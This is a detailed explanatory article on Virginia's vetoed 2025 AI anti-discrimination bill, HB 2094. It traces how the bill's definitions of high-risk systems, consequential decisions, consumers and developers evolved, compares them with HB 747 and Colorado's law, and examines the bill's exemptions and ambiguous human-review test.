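# How Virginia's HB 2094 defined high-risk AI and consequential decisions

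## The bill and its origins in 2024

Virginia's House Bill 2094 (HB 2094) was a 2025 bill to curb discrimination by artificial intelligence (AI) systems in decisions about jobs, housing, credit and similar matters. It would have placed duties on the businesses that build or use such systems. Its sponsor was Michelle Lopes Maldonado, a Democrat in the House of Delegates, the legislature's lower chamber. The legislature passed the bill in February 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it on 24 March. If he had signed it, Virginia would have been the second state, after Colorado, to pass a comprehensive law on discrimination by high-risk AI, according to WilmerHale's *Comprehensive AI Bill Poised for Governor’s Signature in Virginia* (2025), a law firm's summary from four days before the veto.

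Maldonado filed the bill on 7 January 2025. Plural Policy's *HB 2094* (2025), a page that tracks the bill, records that it passed the House 51–47 on 4 February and the Senate 21–19 on 19 February. The Senate had adopted a substitute, a full replacement text from one of its committees, so the bill went back to the House, which accepted the new version 52–46 on 20 February. The enrolled text, the final wording sent to Youngkin, is therefore the Senate's version and not the one Maldonado filed. Youngkin vetoed the bill, and the House sustained the veto on 2 April.

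### How the definitions fit together

HB 2094 covered only some uses of AI. Its definitions set a series of conditions, and a business, such as a landlord who buys software to score rental applicants, had duties only if its case met all of them.

The software first had to be an AI system, which the Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), the enrolled text of HB 2094, defined as a "machine learning-based system" that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions or recommendations, that can influence physical or virtual environments. Machine learning meant building statistical models from data so that they can draw inferences about new data. Software that learned to score applicants from past tenants' payment records would fit this definition, but a rule written by a programmer, such as rejecting anyone whose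 rent would exceed 40% of their income, would not, even if it turned away the same people. The definition also excluded systems still in development, prototyping or research until someone made them available to deployers or consumers.

Virginia's definition covered only systems based on machine learning, while Colorado's covers any "machine-based system," whether or not it learns from data. The two are otherwise almost identical in wording, so Virginia's looks like Colorado's with the word "learning" added. *Artificial Intelligence* (Palissery, 2024), a report for a Virginia legislative commission, reproduces Colorado's definition in an appendix. The European Union's AI Act has a similar definition, but it includes language about autonomy and about systems adapting after deployment that neither state kept.

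The landlord's software also had to be "specifically intended" either to make a consequential decision autonomously or to be a substantial factor in making one. A consequential decision was one with a material legal, or similarly significant, effect on whether a person gets housing or one of the other things the bill listed. Software that scores rental applicants clearly has that purpose. A general chatbot that the landlord consults about an applicant is a harder case, because the definition did not specify whether the developer's intention or the landlord's counted.

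The score also had to contribute enough to the decision for the law to apply. HB 2094 required it to be a "substantial factor", and the definition of that phrase relied on another term, "principal basis", which broadly meant using the output without meaningful human involvement. The clearest case is a landlord who rejects every applicant below a cut-off without looking at the file. A landlord who reads the file and weighs the score against references has a much stronger argument that the law doesn't apply.

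For the bill to apply, the applicant had to be a consumer, meaning a Virginia resident acting in an individual or household context. This would include a family looking for a home but not a company renting flats for its staff. The landlord had to be a deployer, a business using the system to make a consequential decision in Virginia. The software company had to be a developer, a business that builds or substantially modifies such a system and makes it available in Virginia. Exceptions for particular technologies and industries could still exempt the landlord or the software company.

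All of the conditions had to be met, so a broad definition of one could not make up for a narrow definition of another. For example, adding more kinds of decision to the list would not help a rental applicant whose landlord glanced at the score and then considered the file carefully. The bill instructed courts to construe consumer protections broadly and exemptions narrowly, but a definition is not clearly either of those, and the instruction probably would not help in a case that failed one of the conditions outright.

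The bill mainly required covered businesses to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, meaning the use of an AI system that results in unlawful differential treatment of, or impact on, a protected group. Developers had to give deployers documents describing a system's intended uses, its limitations, how they had evaluated it and what they had done about discrimination risks. Deployers needed a risk management program and had to complete an impact assessment before first using a system and before relying on a significant update. They also had to tell consumers about the system when it interacted with them. If an adverse decision drew on personal data from a source other than the consumer, the deployer had to give the consumer the main reasons, a chance to correct the data and an appeal, with human review where practicable. Only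 the attorney general could enforce these rules, so individuals could not sue. Penalties were up to $1,000 per violation, or $1,000 to $10,000 for a willful one, plus legal costs. The attorney general could first offer a business 45 days to fix a violation. The act would have taken effect on 1 July 2026.

### HB 747 and the "controlling factor"

Maldonado had tried a year earlier with HB 747, the Virginia General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Developer Act* (2024). Its text, dated January 2024, already had the basic structure of HB 2094, with duties for developers and deployers, a focus on consequential decisions, and enforcement by the attorney general. Palissery reports that an official estimate allowed two attorneys, an investigator and a paralegal for enforcement, at about $560,000 a year. HB 747 was broader than HB 2094 in one respect, because it also placed duties on developers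 of generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, whether or not anyone used it for consequential decisions.

HB 747's definition of a high-risk system is nearly the same as the 2025 one, with only the adjective in "controlling factor" differing. The system had to be intended either to make a consequential decision on its own or to be a "controlling factor" in one. HB 747 did not define that phrase. In ordinary English a controlling factor settles the matter, so the landlord with the automatic cut-off would be covered. The phrase is harder to apply to a landlord who weighs the score with two references and an interview, and for whom the score tips a close case. One could argue that the score controlled the outcome for that applicant, or that no single factor did. The attorney general and the courts would have had to decide which reading applied.

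HB 747 also had four exceptions for systems with limited roles, such as narrow procedural tasks or preparatory work for an assessment. One covered systems that detect patterns in past decisions, provided they were not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". Maldonado's drafting therefore included from the start the idea that human review might put a system outside the law, although at this stage it qualified one exception and was not part of the main test. By 2025 the exception no longer had that proviso, and human review had become central to "principal basis".

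On 5 February 2024 a House committee proposed a substitute, the Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer Act* (2024). It dropped the separate duties for generative AI, added a definition of "consumer", and kept the term "controlling factor", which was still undefined. The same day, the committee carried the bill over to 2025 by voice vote instead of sending it to the full House for a vote, according to *Artificial Intelligence Developer Act* (2024) on the bill tracker LegiScan.

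### Colorado and the autumn draft

Colorado enacted its own AI law in May 2024, before Virginia's legislators returned to the subject. HB 2094 later used the Colorado law's linking phrase, "substantial factor", but defined it differently, according to a comparison by the law firm Alston & Bird. Colorado's law covers an AI output that is "a basis" for a consequential decision, while Virginia's bill required the output to be the "principal basis". Faegre Drinker (2025), also a law firm, counted this difference among the bill's more industry-friendly features. An output can be one of several bases for a decision, so a landlord who weighs an AI score against references would, on a natural reading, fall within Colorado's wording.

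HB 747 meanwhile went to the Joint Commission on Technology and Science, a permanent body of Virginia delegates and senators that studies technology policy. Maldonado sat on its four-member AI subcommittee, so she helped review her own bill. At the first meeting, on 17 July 2024, members discussed adopting the European Union's definition of AI, according to the commission's *Meeting Summary* (2024) for that day. On 3 September Gates Palissery, a doctoral student working for one of the senators, briefed members on AI legislation in Colorado, Connecticut and Maryland. Maldonado told the same meeting that her goal was to move forward with "adjustments to the definitions", according to the commission's *Meeting Summary* (2024) for September. The chair, Senator Adam Ebbin, directed staff to draft new language with her and Senator Lashrecse Aird, who had a parallel bill on AI in government.

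The working draft that came out of this process replaced "controlling factor" with "substantial factor" in its definition of a high-risk system. Waller and Austin, two Virginia lawyers who had briefed the commission on AI law in July, quoted the new definition while the draft was still before the subcommittee. Aird's bill had the same definition. The change therefore happened between February and the autumn of 2024, before HB 2094 existed.

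It is unclear whether the autumn draft already contained "principal basis". Waller and Austin do not mention the term, but they do not define "substantial factor" either, so the omission is only weak evidence that the draft lacked it. *Virginia AI Bills Could Serve As Nationwide Model* (Waller and Austin, 2025), which discussed HB 2094 a few months later while it was before the legislature, also quotes the linking phrase without its definition. Waller and Austin understood the purpose of the autumn draft as keeping humans "actively involved" in consequential decisions, which may hint that it already had a test about human review. But the remark could also have been prompted by the consumers' right to appeal, or by the draft's version of the old exception for pattern detection, which now referred to "sufficient" instead of "proper" human review. The enrolled text contains "principal basis"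 and takes its wording from the Senate committee's substitute of 12 February 2025, so the term was in the bill by that date.

### Why the phrase changed

The commission's accounts of its AI meetings don't mention the linking phrase or give a reason for the switch. They do show a general wish to match other states. The Virginia Joint Commission on Technology and Science's *Annual Report of Activities* (2024) notes after the September discussion that the definitions would "likely align with similar legislation in other states", and on 16 September Maldonado described many of the changes in the new draft as consistent with other states. Maldonado also wanted the rest of Virginia's code to refer to her bill's provisions rather than repeat them, which gave her a further reason to choose wording that others would recognise. In a November report, Palissery recommended using other states' policies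 as templates and added that policymakers elsewhere had offered to help.

Colorado's law is the obvious template. It was the only comprehensive law of its kind in the country, the members had heard about it at least twice, and the enrolled text defines an AI system in almost the same words. If the drafters took that definition from Colorado, they probably took "substantial factor" too. This is an inference from the wording and timing, and no participant has confirmed it on the record.

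Another possible source is a network of state legislators collaborating on AI bills. MultiState's *Texas Proposal Targets AI Developers, Deployers, and Distributors* predicted that model legislation from a bipartisan group of 200 lawmakers in 45 states would appear in a dozen states the following year, and treated a Texas draft as a likely preview. The group could easily have introduced Colorado's terms to Virginia lawmakers. But the Texas draft used a third linking phrase, "contributing factor", so any template the group shared evidently did not standardize that phrase. The commission's accounts of its AI meetings also do not mention the group.

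Business pressure is a weaker explanation for the change from "controlling factor" to "substantial factor". The objections in the Virginia Joint Commission on Technology and Science's report are about the difficulty of knowing when a software package contains AI and the burden of keeping inventories of it. The report records no complaint about "controlling factor", and such a complaint would have been odd coming from a business. In ordinary usage a factor can be substantial without being controlling, so the new phrase on its own would have brought more systems under the law. Business pressure is a more natural explanation for "principal basis", which narrows the law and was not in Colorado's definition, but the commission's accounts don't mention that term.

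On 3 December 2024 the Virginia Joint Commission on Technology and Science endorsed Maldonado's bill "in concept", a label it used for a draft "still actively being modified". Maldonado told members that she was still changing the bill in response to stakeholders. Five weeks later she filed it as HB 2094.

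## The decisions, people and businesses covered by the 2025 text

Maldonado filed the original version of HB 2094, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2094* (2025), on 7 January. A House committee proposed a substitute under the same title on 27 January, and a Senate committee took up a second substitute on 12 February. The enrolled text uses the wording of the second substitute. Both committees changed which decisions and businesses the bill covered.

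The enrolled text defined a consequential decision as one that affects "the provision or denial to any consumer" of release from incarceration or court supervision (including parole, probation and pardons), education, access to employment, loans and other financial services, access to health care, housing, insurance, marital status or legal services. Earlier drafts had different lists.

| | HB 747 (2024) | Autumn 2024 draft | January 2025 bill | Enrolled text |
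|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on | access | provision, denial, cost or terms | provision, denial, cost or terms | provision or denial |
| Education, housing, insurance | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Criminal justice | "criminal justice" | no | release from incarceration or supervision | release from incarceration or court supervision |
| Employment | employment | employment or an employment opportunity | employment | access to employment |
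| Finance | credit | financial or lending service | financial or lending service | financial or lending service |
| Health care | health care | health care services | health care services | access to health care services |
| Government services | no | essential government service | no | no |
| Legal services | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Marital status | no | no | no | yes |

The autumn column uses Waller and Austin's list of the eight items in that draft. In a February 2025 article, they attributed the same eight to HB 2094, but by then the bill covered parole and no longer covered government services.

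The House committee removed "the cost or terms of", which probably mattered more than any change to the list itself. Suppose a lender's software approves a borrower but assigns her a higher interest rate than similar applicants. The January bill covered that decision because the rate is one of the loan's terms. Under the enrolled text, the lender could have argued that it had provided the loan. The attorney general could have responded that a bad enough rate amounts to a refusal, or that pricing affects the "provision" of credit, but a court would have known that legislators had deleted the words that clearly covered the rate. The same problem would have arisen for a tenant required to pay a larger deposit. HB 747 had covered only effects on "access", so the enrolled text treated prices roughly as HB 747 had.

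"Essential government service" was dropped earlier, between the autumn draft and the January bill. The category was partly unnecessary, since HB 2094 regulated private businesses and Aird had a separate bill for government. But private contractors sometimes run public programs. If a contractor used AI to decide who qualified for food assistance, its decisions would not have fit any category on the final list, though decisions in a housing program could still have fallen under "housing".

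### Job applicants and employees

The definition of "consumer" excluded anyone acting "in a commercial or employment context", yet the bill's list of decisions about consumers included access to employment. HB 747 had the same tension from February 2024, when the House substitute added the definition to a bill that already listed employment decisions. According to Waller and Austin, the wording came from Virginia's privacy law and excluded employees from the bill. Colorado's AI law defines a consumer as a Colorado resident, with no such exclusion.

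The employment law firm Ogletree Deakins thought the two definitions could be reconciled. On its reading, a job applicant is still a consumer because they are looking for work for personal reasons and aren't yet acting for any employer. An employee whose employer uses AI to track hours or score productivity might not be a consumer, because they are acting in an employment context.

Job applicants were probably covered. An employer could have argued that they were excluded because applying for a job is an employment context in any ordinary sense. But that reading would leave "access to employment" covering almost nothing, and courts are reluctant to read a statute that way. The bill's instruction to construe consumer protections broadly also favors covering applicants.

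The bill probably did not cover promotion or dismissal. Someone facing dismissal already has access to employment and is dealing with the employer as an employee rather than as a consumer. Promotion is closer to being covered, since a better job is arguably a new one. But if software ranked an outside candidate and an internal candidate for the same vacancy, the outside candidate would have a good claim to be a consumer and the internal candidate a weak one.

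The switch from "employment" to "access to employment" may therefore have changed less than it seems to. The January bill already had the same definition of "consumer", which could have excluded employees whatever the list included. But the switch removed employees' best argument against that reading, which was that a list covering the "terms" of "employment" would be hard to square with a definition that left out everyone who had a job.

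On 16 February, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) and the Consumer Federation of America asked senators to delete the exclusion so that the bill would protect workers, but the enrolled text kept it. After the bill passed, EPIC complained in *Virginia Legislature Passes Weak AI Bill Full of Loopholes* (2025) that the definition excluded workers. This is probably right about existing employees but too broad if it includes job applicants.

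### Algorithmic discrimination

The bill defined algorithmic discrimination in terms of "unlawful differential treatment or impact" because of a protected trait. The listed traits were race, color, ethnicity, national origin, limited proficiency in English, religion, sex, sexual orientation, reproductive health, age, disability, genetic information and veteran status. The definition also covered any other classification protected by state or federal law, and any trait that someone was wrongly perceived to have.

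HB 2094's definition of algorithmic discrimination covered both differential treatment and differential impact, but only where the result was "unlawful". Software that marks down rental applicants for being over 60 treats them differently because of age. If it instead marks down anyone with a gap in their rental history, it makes no reference to sex, but it has a differential impact if it rejects far more women than men. The bill had no test of its own for whether a result was unlawful, so that would have depended on other law, such as whether the landlord's reason for considering gaps was valid under housing law. The bill mostly added new procedures for avoiding discrimination that was already illegal.

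This also means that the list of traits protects less than it appears to. If no other law stopped a landlord from rejecting someone for poor English, HB 2094 probably would not have done so merely by listing the trait. One could argue that the legislature must have intended the listing to have some effect, but the text doesn't settle the question.

HB 747 had also defined algorithmic discrimination as discrimination that state or federal law prohibited, but only if it was a reasonably foreseeable consequence of using a high-risk system for a consequential decision. HB 2094 moved foreseeability from the definition to the duty of care, which applied to "known or reasonably foreseeable" risks. Unforeseeable harm could therefore count as algorithmic discrimination without putting the business in breach of that duty.

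Three things did not count as algorithmic discrimination:

- A developer or deployer could offer, license or use a high-risk system solely to test itself for discrimination or otherwise ensure that it complied with the law.
- A business could expand its pool of applicants, customers or participants to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination.
- Private clubs and other establishments not in fact open to the public, as described in Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, were outside the definition.

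Without the self-testing exclusion, a business that ran a biased model to measure the bias would be creating evidence against itself.

In a letter to the Senate committee on 11 February, Consumer Reports (2025), a consumer advocacy organization, objected to the bill's whole approach and asked for a ban on discriminatory systems, as in older civil rights laws, instead of a duty of care. A business that met the bill's largely procedural requirements would get a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care, even if its system had discriminated. Consumer Reports feared that an employer could comply with HB 2094 while violating employment discrimination law, which would confuse juries, and that courts might carry the weaker standard over into existing law. Under the enrolled text, complying with the act would not relieve anyone of liability under causes of action that existed before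 1 July 2026. This preserved the older claims but would not have made a trial involving both standards less confusing for juries.

### Developers, deployers and the companies in between

Under the enrolled text, a company that built or substantially modified a high-risk system was a developer only if the system was available to "deployers or consumers" in Virginia.

The Senate committee's draft of 12 February fixed a flaw in the definition by adding the words "deployers or". Earlier drafts, including the autumn one, had required that the system be provided to consumers. Read literally, this left out most of the companies that the bill was aimed at. A firm that sells résumé-screening software to employers never provides it to the applicants, and an employer that is a corporation can't be a consumer. Yet the same drafts required developers to give documents to deployers, so the drafters clearly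 expected developers to have business customers. A court might have interpreted the definition more broadly, but a software company facing penalties would have had a strong textual defense.

A business that both developed and deployed an AI system did not have to produce the developer's documents unless it provided the system to an unaffiliated deployer or another law required them. It still had the deployer's duties, including the impact assessment.

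A deployer that made an "intentional and substantial modification" to a system it had bought also had to meet the developer's documentation and disclosure requirements. For an ordinary AI system, this meant a deliberate change that created a new material risk of algorithmic discrimination. For a general-purpose model, which can perform a wide range of tasks, a change also counted if it materially changed the model's purpose, affected its compliance, or created a new reasonably foreseeable risk.

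The definition excluded two kinds of change. The first was a deployer's customization of a tool for legitimate, nondiscriminatory business reasons, if it stayed within the tool's scope and purpose and did not materially change the risks of discrimination. The Senate also added the last condition; the House substitute had exempted customization even if it made discrimination more likely. The second was change that occurred as a system continued to learn after deployment, if the deployer or its contractor had determined the change in advance and included it in the initial impact assessment.

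A landlord that adjusted a cut-off score for a sound business reason would probably have remained only a deployer, but one that retrained the software on years of its own biased decisions would probably have become a developer too. The developer requirements had an exception for businesses that use their own systems, so if the second landlord kept the retrained software to itself, it may have had no documents to produce.

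Early drafts also regulated companies between the developer and the deployer. Waller and Austin describe the autumn draft's "integrator" category, which covered companies that knowingly build an AI system into a software application and put the application on the market. They note that neither Colorado's law nor the European Union's AI Act has this category. The draft required integrators to adopt an acceptable use policy and to tell deployers whose AI system the product contained and how the integrator had altered it.

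The January bill kept integrators and also covered "distributors", companies other than the developer that make an AI system available in the market. Distributors had heavier duties than integrators. They had to use reasonable care to protect consumers and immediately withdraw, disable or recall any high-risk system they had reason to think broke the rules. A software reseller would therefore have had to judge whether another company had complied with the law.

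The House committee dropped distributors on 27 January but kept integrators. It treated integrators as developers only for their own substantial modifications, and required them to pass the developer's documents on to deployers. The Senate committee then dropped integrators too. Under the enrolled text, a company that turned someone else's model into a tenant-screening product would often have been a developer anyway, since it had built a system for that purpose. A reseller that changed nothing had no duties. Developers owed their documents to deployers and other developers, but the bill no longer required a company between them to forward the documents, so some might not have arrived.

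### Government bodies and the parole item

Developers and deployers had to be "persons", and HB 2094 excluded "any government or political subdivision" from that term. The state board that decides on parole in Virginia, the governor who grants pardons and the judges who order probation therefore could not be deployers. This exclusion removed most of what the first item on the list of consequential decisions seemed to cover.

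The exclusion also protected some vendors. A company that sold risk-scoring software only to the parole board would not have been a developer, because the board wasn't a deployer and the company didn't make the software available to consumers. That left private businesses whose own decisions materially affect someone's release, such as a contractor that supervises people on probation and uses AI to decide whom to report for violations. A vendor that supplied the contractor would be a developer. If it sold the same product to the parole board, its duty of care might have extended to the prisoners the board assessed, but it would not have had to give the board its documentation.

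The House committee's addition of marital status is even harder to explain. Officials issue marriage licenses and courts grant divorces, and few, if any, private businesses seem to provide or deny anyone a marital status.

Other items were much narrower than they appeared. The bill covered private colleges but probably not public universities, and the same public-private division applied to employers, landlords and hospitals.

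The Senate committee's 12 February version of a companion bill, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2046* (2025), would have regulated "public bodies" that developed or used high-risk AI. It kept the autumn draft's list of consequential decisions, including the phrases "essential government service", "employment or an employment opportunity" and "the cost or terms of", and set a lower threshold for how much the AI had to contribute to a decision. It would also have required state contracts for high-risk systems negotiated from July 2027 to include a compliance clause, which would have reached some vendors that HB 2094 missed.

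HB 2094 listed parole but excluded the parole board. HB 2046 covered the board, but because it didn't list parole, the board's use of AI would have come under that bill only if parole counts as an essential government service, which is a stretch. HB 2046 applied only to state government. Its definition of a public body excluded counties, cities, towns and local or regional authorities, so a city that used AI to screen job applicants would have fallen under neither bill.

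HB 2094 exempted from its obligations any system acquired by or for the federal government, unless the system made, or was a substantial factor in making, a decision about employment or housing. Consumer Reports told senators that it could not see why this exemption was needed.

### Banks, insurers and health care

The bill's remaining exemptions mostly concerned industries with their own regulators. These exemptions directly affected lending, insurance and health care, three of the nine areas.

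For lending, the enrolled text treated banks, credit unions, savings institutions and mortgage lenders, as well as their affiliates, subsidiaries and service providers, as meeting the bill's obligations if the institution was "subject to the jurisdiction of any state or federal regulator" under published guidance or regulations that apply to the use of high-risk AI systems. The sentence setting out this condition is incomplete and ends mid-clause with the words "and such guidance or regulations".

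The January bill contained the missing conditions. A state or federal prudential regulator had to have the power to examine the institution, and the guidance had to impose requirements substantially equivalent to HB 2094's and at least as stringent. The guidance also had to require regular audits for compliance with antidiscrimination law and the mitigation of algorithmic discrimination. The House committee cut these conditions but left the words that introduced them, and the sentence was still incomplete when the bill reached Youngkin. The committee also added mortgage lenders and savings institutions, and the enrolled text added service providers.

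A court would probably have ignored the stray words and asked only whether a regulator had jurisdiction under some guidance on high-risk AI. Ogletree Deakins described the exemption as one for financial institutions that "adhere to their own AI risk standards", but the remaining words did not require a bank to adhere to anything. A bank would mainly have struggled to show that guidance written for statistical models in general applied to "high-risk" AI. If a bank could show this, the lending item would have applied mainly to other lenders, such as a finance company with no connection to a bank.

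The insurance exemption had a complete condition, but an easy one to meet. The State Corporation Commission, Virginia's insurance regulator, or a comparable federal body had to regulate and supervise the insurer. The insurer also had to be subject to examination under one of two sets of rules:

- existing rules on unfair trade practices and unfair discrimination prohibited by the state's insurance code; or
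- published guidance or regulations on high-risk AI that help to prevent and mitigate algorithmic discrimination.

An ordinary Virginia insurer would presumably meet the first alternative without any rules specific to AI. The exemption also covered systems developed "by or for" an insurer for use in the business of insurance, so it protected software vendors too. This left the insurance item covering only marginal cases, such as an independent broker using its own tool. Removing "cost or terms" made little difference to insurance premiums because the insurers that set them were mostly exempt.

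The health care exemption is harder to interpret because its grammar is ambiguous. It applied to a business that (i) "facilitates or engages in the provision of telehealth services" or (ii) is a covered entity under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, and is providing either (a) AI-generated health care recommendations that a health care provider must act to implement or (b) services that use AI for an administrative, quality measurement or security function, or to improve internal costs or performance.

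On the most natural reading, these limits apply only to the HIPAA entities, and telehealth businesses are exempt unconditionally. A hospital that offered video appointments could then have claimed exemption from the entire law. Ogletree Deakins read the limits as applying to both groups. The bill's instruction to construe exemptions narrowly supports that reading, but its numbering does not. The House committee added the telehealth exemption, which was not in the January bill.

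The exemption was broad even for HIPAA entities. If software recommended against a treatment and a doctor had to act on the recommendation, the hospital would have been exempt. A health plan that used AI to refuse coverage might have called this an administrative function, a term the bill did not define. Consumer Reports questioned the HIPAA exemption because the privacy law has a different purpose. EPIC went further and said the bill exempted health care providers as an entire industry, which is accurate only on the broad reading of the telehealth clause. On the narrow reading, a hospital would still have had duties if its software automatically refused patients access to care and the refusal was not an administrative function.

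The exemption for federally approved systems applied across industries. It covered anyone who developed, deployed or intentionally modified a high-risk system that a federal agency had "approved, authorized, certified, cleared, developed, or granted" within its authority. Approval or development by an entity that the Federal Housing Finance Agency regulates, such as the mortgage company Fannie Mae, had the same effect. A system also qualified if it complied with standards set by such an agency or entity, provided those standards were substantially equivalent to HB 2094's or stricter. This equivalence requirement applied only to the standards. A diagnostic tool that a federal agency had cleared as safe and effective would therefore have qualified even if the agency had never examined it for discrimination, and so would mortgage software developed by Fannie Mae.

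A business claiming any of these exemptions had to prove that it qualified. Several exemptions covered the whole business rather than just the regulated activity, so EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America asked senators to narrow them. An insurer that met the condition was exempt from the entire chapter, and a qualifying bank was treated as meeting every obligation in it. Either could have used AI to reject job applicants without an impact assessment or a duty of care under HB 2094, even though hiring is unrelated to insurance or banking regulation.

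## The "principal basis" test and what it left out

A business with no exemption had duties only if its software was high-risk, meaning it was specifically intended to make a consequential decision autonomously or to be a substantial factor in one. The Virginia General Assembly's enrolled text defined a substantial factor as one that came from an AI system, could alter the outcome, and "uses the principal basis" for making the decision. It defined principal basis as using a high-risk AI system's output to make a decision without certain kinds of human input.

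These definitions are circular. To find out whether its résumé-scoring tool is high-risk, an employer has to ask whether the score is a substantial factor in a decision, which means asking whether it is the principal basis. But only the output of a high-risk system can be a principal basis. A court would probably have ignored the word "high-risk" in the definition of "principal basis." The second sentence of the definition of "substantial factor" supports this reading, because it refers to the output of any AI system.

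Even without the circularity, "substantial factor" added little to "autonomously make". If an employer rejects people by score and no human is involved, the software has more or less made the decision autonomously. "Substantial factor" could still matter in a few cases, such as when an AI tool only produces the score and an ordinary program applies the cut-off, so the tool determines the outcome without strictly making the decision. A more important case is when a person formally decides but follows the score without real thought, and the bill was ambiguous about that.

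EPIC complained that the bill regulated only systems "specifically intended to autonomously make" consequential decisions. The complaint omits the second half of the definition, but if that half added so little, the complaint is nearly right.

HB 2094 defined "principal basis" in exactly the same words from its first draft in January, so it was narrower than HB 747 and Colorado's law but not narrower than its own first draft. Colorado's definition of "substantial factor" includes both "a basis" and "assists in", according to *Virginia’s Artificial Intelligence Bill Nears the Finish Line*, a comparison by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon. Virginia's definition had "principal basis" in place of both phrases.

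The Senate committee's draft of 12 February changed a verb in the definition of a substantial factor. In the January text and the House substitute, it was a factor that "is" the principal basis. In the Senate draft, it was one that "uses" the principal basis, which barely makes sense because a factor can't use anything. The change looks like a drafting error, and a court would probably have read "uses" as "is".

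### Any human involvement, or meaningful review

In the definition of "principal basis", the word "without" is followed by (i) "human review, oversight, involvement, or intervention" or (ii) "meaningful consideration by a human". The "or" between the two items allows two readings.

On the any-involvement reading, an output is the principal basis for a decision only if human involvement and meaningful consideration are both missing. This is how people normally use "without A or B", since coffee without milk or sugar has neither. A recruiter who clicks "approve" on a list of rejections is involved, so the bill doesn't apply. On the meaningful-review reading, an output is the principal basis if either one is missing. The bill then applies to the recruiter's rejections, because the click is involvement but not meaningful consideration.

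Courts try to avoid readings that make some of a statute's words redundant, but both readings do that here. Anyone who meaningfully considers an output is also involved. The any-involvement reading therefore reduces to "without human involvement", which makes item (ii) unnecessary, and the meaningful-review reading reduces to "without meaningful consideration", which makes item (i) unnecessary. The second redundancy is easier to explain, because a drafter might well state the obvious case, where there is no human at all, and then extend it to humans who don't meaningfully consider the output. A drafter would have less reason to add the word "meaningful" if any involvement was enough.

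Other parts of the enrolled text also support the meaningful-review reading. The bill required deployers to tell consumers about "any human components" of a high-risk system, which suggests that a high-risk system could have them. It also required developers to explain how an individual should monitor the system while it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. If any human oversight took a system outside the bill, a deployer could have avoided the bill's requirements by following those instructions. An employer could reply that monitoring a system's general performance is different from overseeing a particular decision.

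The bill's instruction to construe consumer protections broadly could also support the meaningful-review reading, because these words are ambiguous. But the bill carried civil penalties, and a business would have argued that it shouldn't be penalized for misreading an "or". The meaningful-review reading seems stronger, though a company could have held the other in good faith.

People who wrote about the bill at the time didn't agree either. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's alert, *Virginia Poised to Become Second State to Enact Comprehensive AI Legislation*, described the covered systems as operating "without human oversight" in one passage and "without meaningful human oversight" in another. Shook, Hardy & Bacon repeated the ambiguous "or". In an opinion piece for Cardinal News (2025), the Democratic fund manager Renee Ding defended the bill as covering systems that decide "with no human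 input". Omaar (2025), who opposed the bill in *Virginia’s AI Bill Is a Misfire*, thought it covered systems that "significantly influence" decisions. None of them analyzed the wording, so they are better evidence that it was unclear than of what it meant.

### Intended purposes and excluded technologies

Consumer Reports took "specifically intended" to mean intended by the developer, and warned senators that a developer could avoid the law by marketing its tool as "assisting" in decisions.

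Suppose a vendor's manual tells employers to review every score, but an employer ignores it and rejects people automatically. If the vendor's intention counts, the tool is not high-risk, and the employer has no duties because a deployer is someone who uses a high-risk system. If the employer's intention counts, the employer is covered. The vendor would still have a good defense, since the developer's duty of care extended only to risks from "the intended and contracted uses".

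The definition also excepted systems intended for any of four purposes:

- performing a narrow procedural task;
- improving the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- detecting decision-making patterns, or deviations from them;
- performing a preparatory task for an assessment relevant to a consequential decision.

The same four exceptions appear in almost the same words in Article 6(3) of the European Union's AI Act, which uses them to exempt some systems from its high-risk rules. But the European version has safeguards that the enrolled text lacked. Its exception for pattern detection includes a human-review condition that was also in HB 747 but that HB 2094 dropped. A system that profiles people also stays high-risk under the European law, whatever its purpose. Scoring job applicants on their personal data would normally count as profiling, so a European vendor could not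 avoid the rules by calling the score preparatory, as a vendor could have tried to do in Virginia.

Consumer Reports asked senators to delete all four exceptions. It pointed out that the bill didn't define "narrow procedural task", which left open whether screening and scoring résumés could count as one. A court might have treated the exceptions as exemptions and read them narrowly. But the bill put the burden of proof on businesses only for exemptions in a different section, so the attorney general would probably have had to prove that a system was high-risk.

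Finally, the definition excluded 19 technologies. The January bill listed 18, and the House committee added autonomous vehicles. Most are harmless, such as calculators, spreadsheets, spell-checkers, firewalls, web hosting, and video games. Many of these don't use machine learning and would not have been AI systems anyway.

Two of the exclusions could have mattered. The first covered anti-fraud technology that didn't use facial recognition. Ogletree Deakins noted that this would help employers who face fraudulent applications for remote jobs. It would also have protected a tool that wrongly flagged honest applicants, even if nobody checked the flags. The second covered technology that communicates with consumers in natural language to give information, recommendations or answers, which in practice means chatbots. The operator needed an acceptable use policy that prohibited discriminatory or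 unlawful content, but the exclusion didn't depend on whether the policy worked. A bank's chatbot that steered some customers away from a loan might have been excluded. A chatbot that interviewed and ranked job applicants probably would not have been, because its purpose is to assess people rather than inform them.

### An example with 400 job applicants

Suppose a Virginia employer receives 400 applications for a job. It buys a tool, built for hiring, that scores each application and recommends the top 40 for interview. Assume that none of the exceptions applies and that the applicants count as consumers. The employer could use the scores in three ways:

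1. The software sends rejections to the other 360 applicants and nobody looks at them.
2. A recruiter scrolls through the list and approves all 360 rejections in half an hour, or about five seconds each.
3. A recruiter reads every file and weighs the score against experience and references.

| Would the law cover it? | HB 747 | Colorado's 2024 law | HB 2094, any-involvement reading | HB 2094, meaningful-review reading |
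|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic rejection | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Recruiter glances and follows the score | probably | yes | no | yes |
| Recruiter weighs the score with other factors | probably not | yes | no | no |

The HB 747 answers are guesses because that bill never defined "controlling factor". Colorado's law covers all three because the score assists in the decision and could change it.

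HB 2094 differs from Colorado's law in the third case under either reading, so resolving the ambiguity in favor of consumers would not have removed that difference. The ambiguity matters in the second case, which may also be the easiest for an employer to arrange. Under the any-involvement reading, if a recruiter spends half an hour on 360 rejections, all of them fall outside the law.

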